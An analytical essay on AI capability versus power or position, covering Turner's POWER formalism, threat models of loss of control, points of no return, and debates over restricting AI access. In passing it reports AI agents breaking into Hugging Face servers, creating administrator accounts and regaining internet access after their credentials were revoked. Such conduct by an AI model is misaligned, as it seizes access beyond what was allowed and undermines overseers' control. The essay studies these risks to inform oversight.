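People have long exchanged skill, money and influence for one another, usually losing some value in the exchange. In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu distinguished economic capital, such as money and property, from cultural capital, such as education, and social capital, or useful connections. Each can yield the others, but only with time and effort. A rich family can pay for piano lessons, but the child still has to practise. Connections take years of visits and favours, and may be worth nothing if the other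 person never reciprocates.

The need to practise is a much smaller obstacle for AI systems. Nobody can copy a pianist's skill into another person, but a developer can copy a trained model to a new machine in the time it takes to transfer the files. Conversion should therefore be faster for AI systems than Bourdieu's examples suggest, at least once the model is trained. Trust is still slow to build because it depends on other people.

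In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that political resources are much harder than money to transfer from one use to another. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless in a crisis that calls for conventional ones, if there is no time to reload. With a few more hours, the crews could change the bombs, so how well a resource transfers depends partly on the time horizon.

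Some of an AI system's holdings transfer as badly as those aircraft. Administrator control of OpenAI's package service helped agents reach other computers, but they could not have used it to pay a supplier or win a customer. Money is far more flexible, which is one reason a small legal income might be worth more to a system than an impressive break-in. The losses also compound. If each conversion wastes half the value, turning capability into position and back leaves a quarter, so the system's position would have to grow fourfold in between for it to get back to where it started.

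### A mathematical version

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a definition of power that also works well as a definition of position. They describe the world as a set of states and let an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A goal, R, assigns a reward to each state. V\*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s if it played perfectly for that goal. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so the agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Then

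POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent is stuck in one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states, its POWER is 3/4. Having more options raises POWER even though the agent's goal is unspecified.

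We can then define capability by how close a system comes to perfect play. If V(s) is what the system would actually collect, its shortfall is

shortfall(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over goals of [V\*(s) − V(s)]

and its real prospects are POWER(s) minus the shortfall. A system that has two states to choose from and picks the better one 80% of the time can expect 0.6 per step, which is 0.07 less than a perfect player. One that picks at random can expect 0.5, no more than if it had been shut down. POWER stays the same whoever is playing, so at any one moment the two quantities are separate.

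The distinction blurs as soon as the system starts to act, because capability and position then change each other. Suppose the system has to make one choice at each step, and any mistake shuts it down for good. After 50 steps, a system that chooses correctly 99% of the time has a 61% chance of still running, while one that chooses correctly 95% of the time has an 8% chance. Both started in the same position, but a small difference in skill led to a large difference in position. Position also affects capability when a system reaches a state that gives it more compute or a chance to train, which reduces its shortfall in skill.

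If we count the model itself as part of the state, the distinction disappears. Perfect play would then include improving the model, so POWER would cover every skill the system could acquire. Over a long horizon, a poor model with a reliable way to improve itself would have almost as much POWER as an excellent one.

### When does the starting position stop mattering?

Turner and colleagues prove a result that makes the argument against the distinction more precise. Suppose an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, with certainty. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For states further apart, the limit is the number of steps times 1 − γ, as long as the agent can reverse each step.

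| Horizon in steps | Largest difference, states one step apart | Largest difference, states 30 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | No useful limit |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

A patient agent therefore gains almost nothing from starting in the better of two states if it can easily move between them. Shutdown is different because the agent can't come back, so the gap between 2/3 and 1/2 remains however long the horizon is. Starting position can matter in the long run only when some moves are hard to reverse. For an AI system, those include deletion, the loss of its only copy and exclusion from a network it cannot re-enter.

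The proof assumes perfect play and does not cover rivals. A weak system might never find the way back to a better state, and in the real world a rival may block it. For both reasons, starting position matters for longer than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues also prove that where an agent can be shut down, perfect play for most goals involves keeping options open. They make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

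POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. This dependence on goals is Baldwin's objection in mathematical form. A database of chemical structures and a large advertising budget might have the same POWER on average, but the database would be much more useful for designing a drug.

The shortfall also varies. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) measured it exactly for chess positions with six or fewer pieces, all of which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the player's result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. They analysed 24.6 million positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from international tournaments. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders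 much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

A beginner would much rather play a drawn chess position where 19 of the 20 legal moves keep the draw than one where only a single move does. A perfect player would have no preference. Anderson and colleagues note that, of two moves that should both lead to a draw, one may give the opponent more chances to go wrong. The practical value of a position therefore depends on the skill of both players, and no single rating captures how a player will do in every position. Similarly, a model's average score on a set of tests is a rough guide to what it would do with access to a particular company.

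### Apollo Research's "state of vulnerability"

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, largely set the distinction aside over long horizons. They use "loss of control" for events ranging from those that people can contain, at great cost, to human extinction. They describe society as being in a "state of vulnerability" when an AI system has enough capability and access to cause such an event, or "could independently acquire" them. This definition covers both a system that already runs a power grid and one that has no access to the grid but could take control of it by itself.

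Stix and colleagues describe two routes to this state. On the human-led route, people give a system wide access to something important because they misjudge it, accept the risk for the benefits, or fear falling behind competitors. On the AI-led route, a system gets around its restrictions, for example by exploiting a software flaw. The routes roughly match granted and taken position, although they also expect future systems to manipulate people into granting more access.

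Vulnerability leads to disaster only if something goes wrong, which could be misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Until then, loss of control is "suspended". The system may be gathering resources, or safeguards may be holding it back, and people may not know which. Since nobody can rule out a malfunction over a system's whole working life, Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

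The word "eventually" makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. If the chance of a disastrous failure is 1% a year, it reaches 63% over a century but only about 10% over a decade. If the chance is 0.01% a year, it reaches only 1% over a century. We can't determine which of these cases we are in by counting the paths in a diagram. The definition, like the concept of reachable capabilities, also leaves out how long a system would need to gain access.

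The evidence is also incomplete. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception, persuasion and self-preservation, and rated loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, which came largely from artificial tests, rather than the probability of losing control. They left out cases where people willingly hand over decisions, so their rating is of little use in judging the human-led route.

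Stix and colleagues rely on the distinction for the near future. They recommend limiting where people deploy a system, what tools and resources it can reach and what it may do with them, because researchers don't yet know which capabilities would lead to loss of control. An operator can refuse a system access to a payment network without knowing which capabilities those are. They expect such limits to become less effective as systems get better at evading them and the rewards for relaxing them grow.

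In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith describes a similar condition, "global vulnerability", in which people stay in charge only because they restrict AI systems' options or because the systems choose not to seek power. A system's motives are neither capability nor position, and they may keep it from turning one into the other at all. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task and cares about nothing that happens afterwards, it has little reason to use the time to acquire computers, even if it would be good at that.

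### Can people stop capability from becoming power?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should distinguish capability from power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and attribute the growth of human power to better knowledge and tools rather than biology. They accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people would lose control only if capability turned into power and the system then used that power against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capability from turning into power, while people who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can, so they concentrate on giving AI systems the right goals.

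"AI as Normal Technology" suggests giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold and making its actions reversible. The paper argues against having a person approve every action, because the reviewer would soon approve everything automatically, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. It also predicts that systems will gain access to important decisions only after proving reliable at less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with important decisions.

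In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. One example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on relying on it, so a system can evidently fail in public and still keep its position. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their institutions.

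The AI Futures Project agrees that restrictions are useful while AI systems are close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions. It doubts they would work against much more capable systems, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence service. It also objects to replacing "intelligence" with "power", because it thinks this makes the issue harder to understand. Both concepts seem necessary, since power is the better measure of how much harm a system could do now, but how hard it will be to keep power from the system depends more on its capability.

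The two sides also disagree about how much further AI capability can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that experiments on persuasion usually ask people to give up little or nothing, as with the 10-cent donations described earlier. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since forecasters have kept surpassing earlier records. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, persuasion will remain a limited way to gain position even over long horizons, but nobody has run the high-stakes experiment that would settle the question.

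The claim that access follows reliability covers only position that someone grants. It doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody gave the agents access to the company's servers. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that capabilities close to the best available reach the public within a few months. They therefore want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves.

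Monitoring and cancelled credentials, measures of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour, eventually ended the agents' access. So far, such measures have been better at limiting how long AI systems hold stolen position than at preventing them from taking it. That may be enough as long as a system can't do anything irreversible in a few days.

### What the distinction is still good for

People would have to measure capability and position separately even if the two always ended up in the same proportions. Testers measure capability by giving a system tasks and a fixed budget, while auditors measure position by listing the system's accounts, keys, funds and permissions, and the people who act on its advice. OpenAI could not have learned from a benchmark that its agents had created 22 administrator accounts, or from a list of accounts how good the agents were at creating more.

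People also limit capability and position by different means. An owner can cancel a password in seconds, but a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill has to retrain the model or withdraw it. Cancelling the password leaves the skill in place. When OpenAI revoked agents' credentials, the agents were back on the internet three days later. Retraining a model does not revoke a key that an earlier version left in shared storage.

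A system can lose all its position in an afternoon, because position depends on what people and other machines allow. Its capability lasts until someone deletes or changes the model's files, although its lead over rivals shrinks as they improve. The difference matters most when a model escapes, because responders need to know how quickly the escaped copy could replace the permissions it lost.

The right interval between measurements depends on the system's fastest way of turning capability into position or position into capability. A weekly review of permissions would have been nearly useless against the agents that spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. A yearly review might be enough for a system that can gain authority only by winning the trust of a hospital's managers.

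### Is there a point of no return?

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues that people could lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover years before it happens. The date that matters for planning is the "point of no return", when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. After that, AI systems might take years to gain visible control. Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, gives three examples:

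- A laboratory has a superhuman AI system safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and competitors are about to build and release their own.
- Many weaker systems are so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of powerful positions.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments will not take the risk seriously, although AI systems can do little else well.

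The confined system has great capability and almost no position, the profitable systems have modest capability and a lot of position, and the persuasion tools have one narrow skill. People could pass a point of no return with very different mixes of capability and position, which supports the view that the mix matters little in the long run. But the measures that would have helped beforehand differ in each case. Better security at the laboratory would do nothing about the profitable systems, and limits on those systems' permissions would not repair public debate.

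One objection to the idea of a point of no return is that any such point depends on what people can do, not just on the AI system. Suppose an AI system's holdings start at one unit and grow by 20% a month. A government that can take back at most 10 units would be too late after about 13 months, while one that can take back 100 would have about 25 months. Either government could postpone that date by preparing.

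Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by the influence of a particular group of people, which partly answers the objection. He accepts that they may lose this influence gradually over several years. The process may already have begun. If a government's chance of reversing a bad decision fell from 80% to 40% to 20% over successive years, the date of the point of no return would depend on how low a chance counted as none. It would be more useful to ask how much harder intervention becomes with each year of delay.

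*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that control is never simply present or absent. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control depends on whose goals they are and how important they are. A hospital might be unable to overrule its AI scheduling system but still decide which treatments to offer, while its patients might have lost their say in both.

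On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If thousands of AI purchasing agents reacted to one another's orders and disrupted a country's food supply, shoppers would be unable to get what they needed. The agents might have no more money or authority than before, in which case an audit of their position would show nothing unusual.
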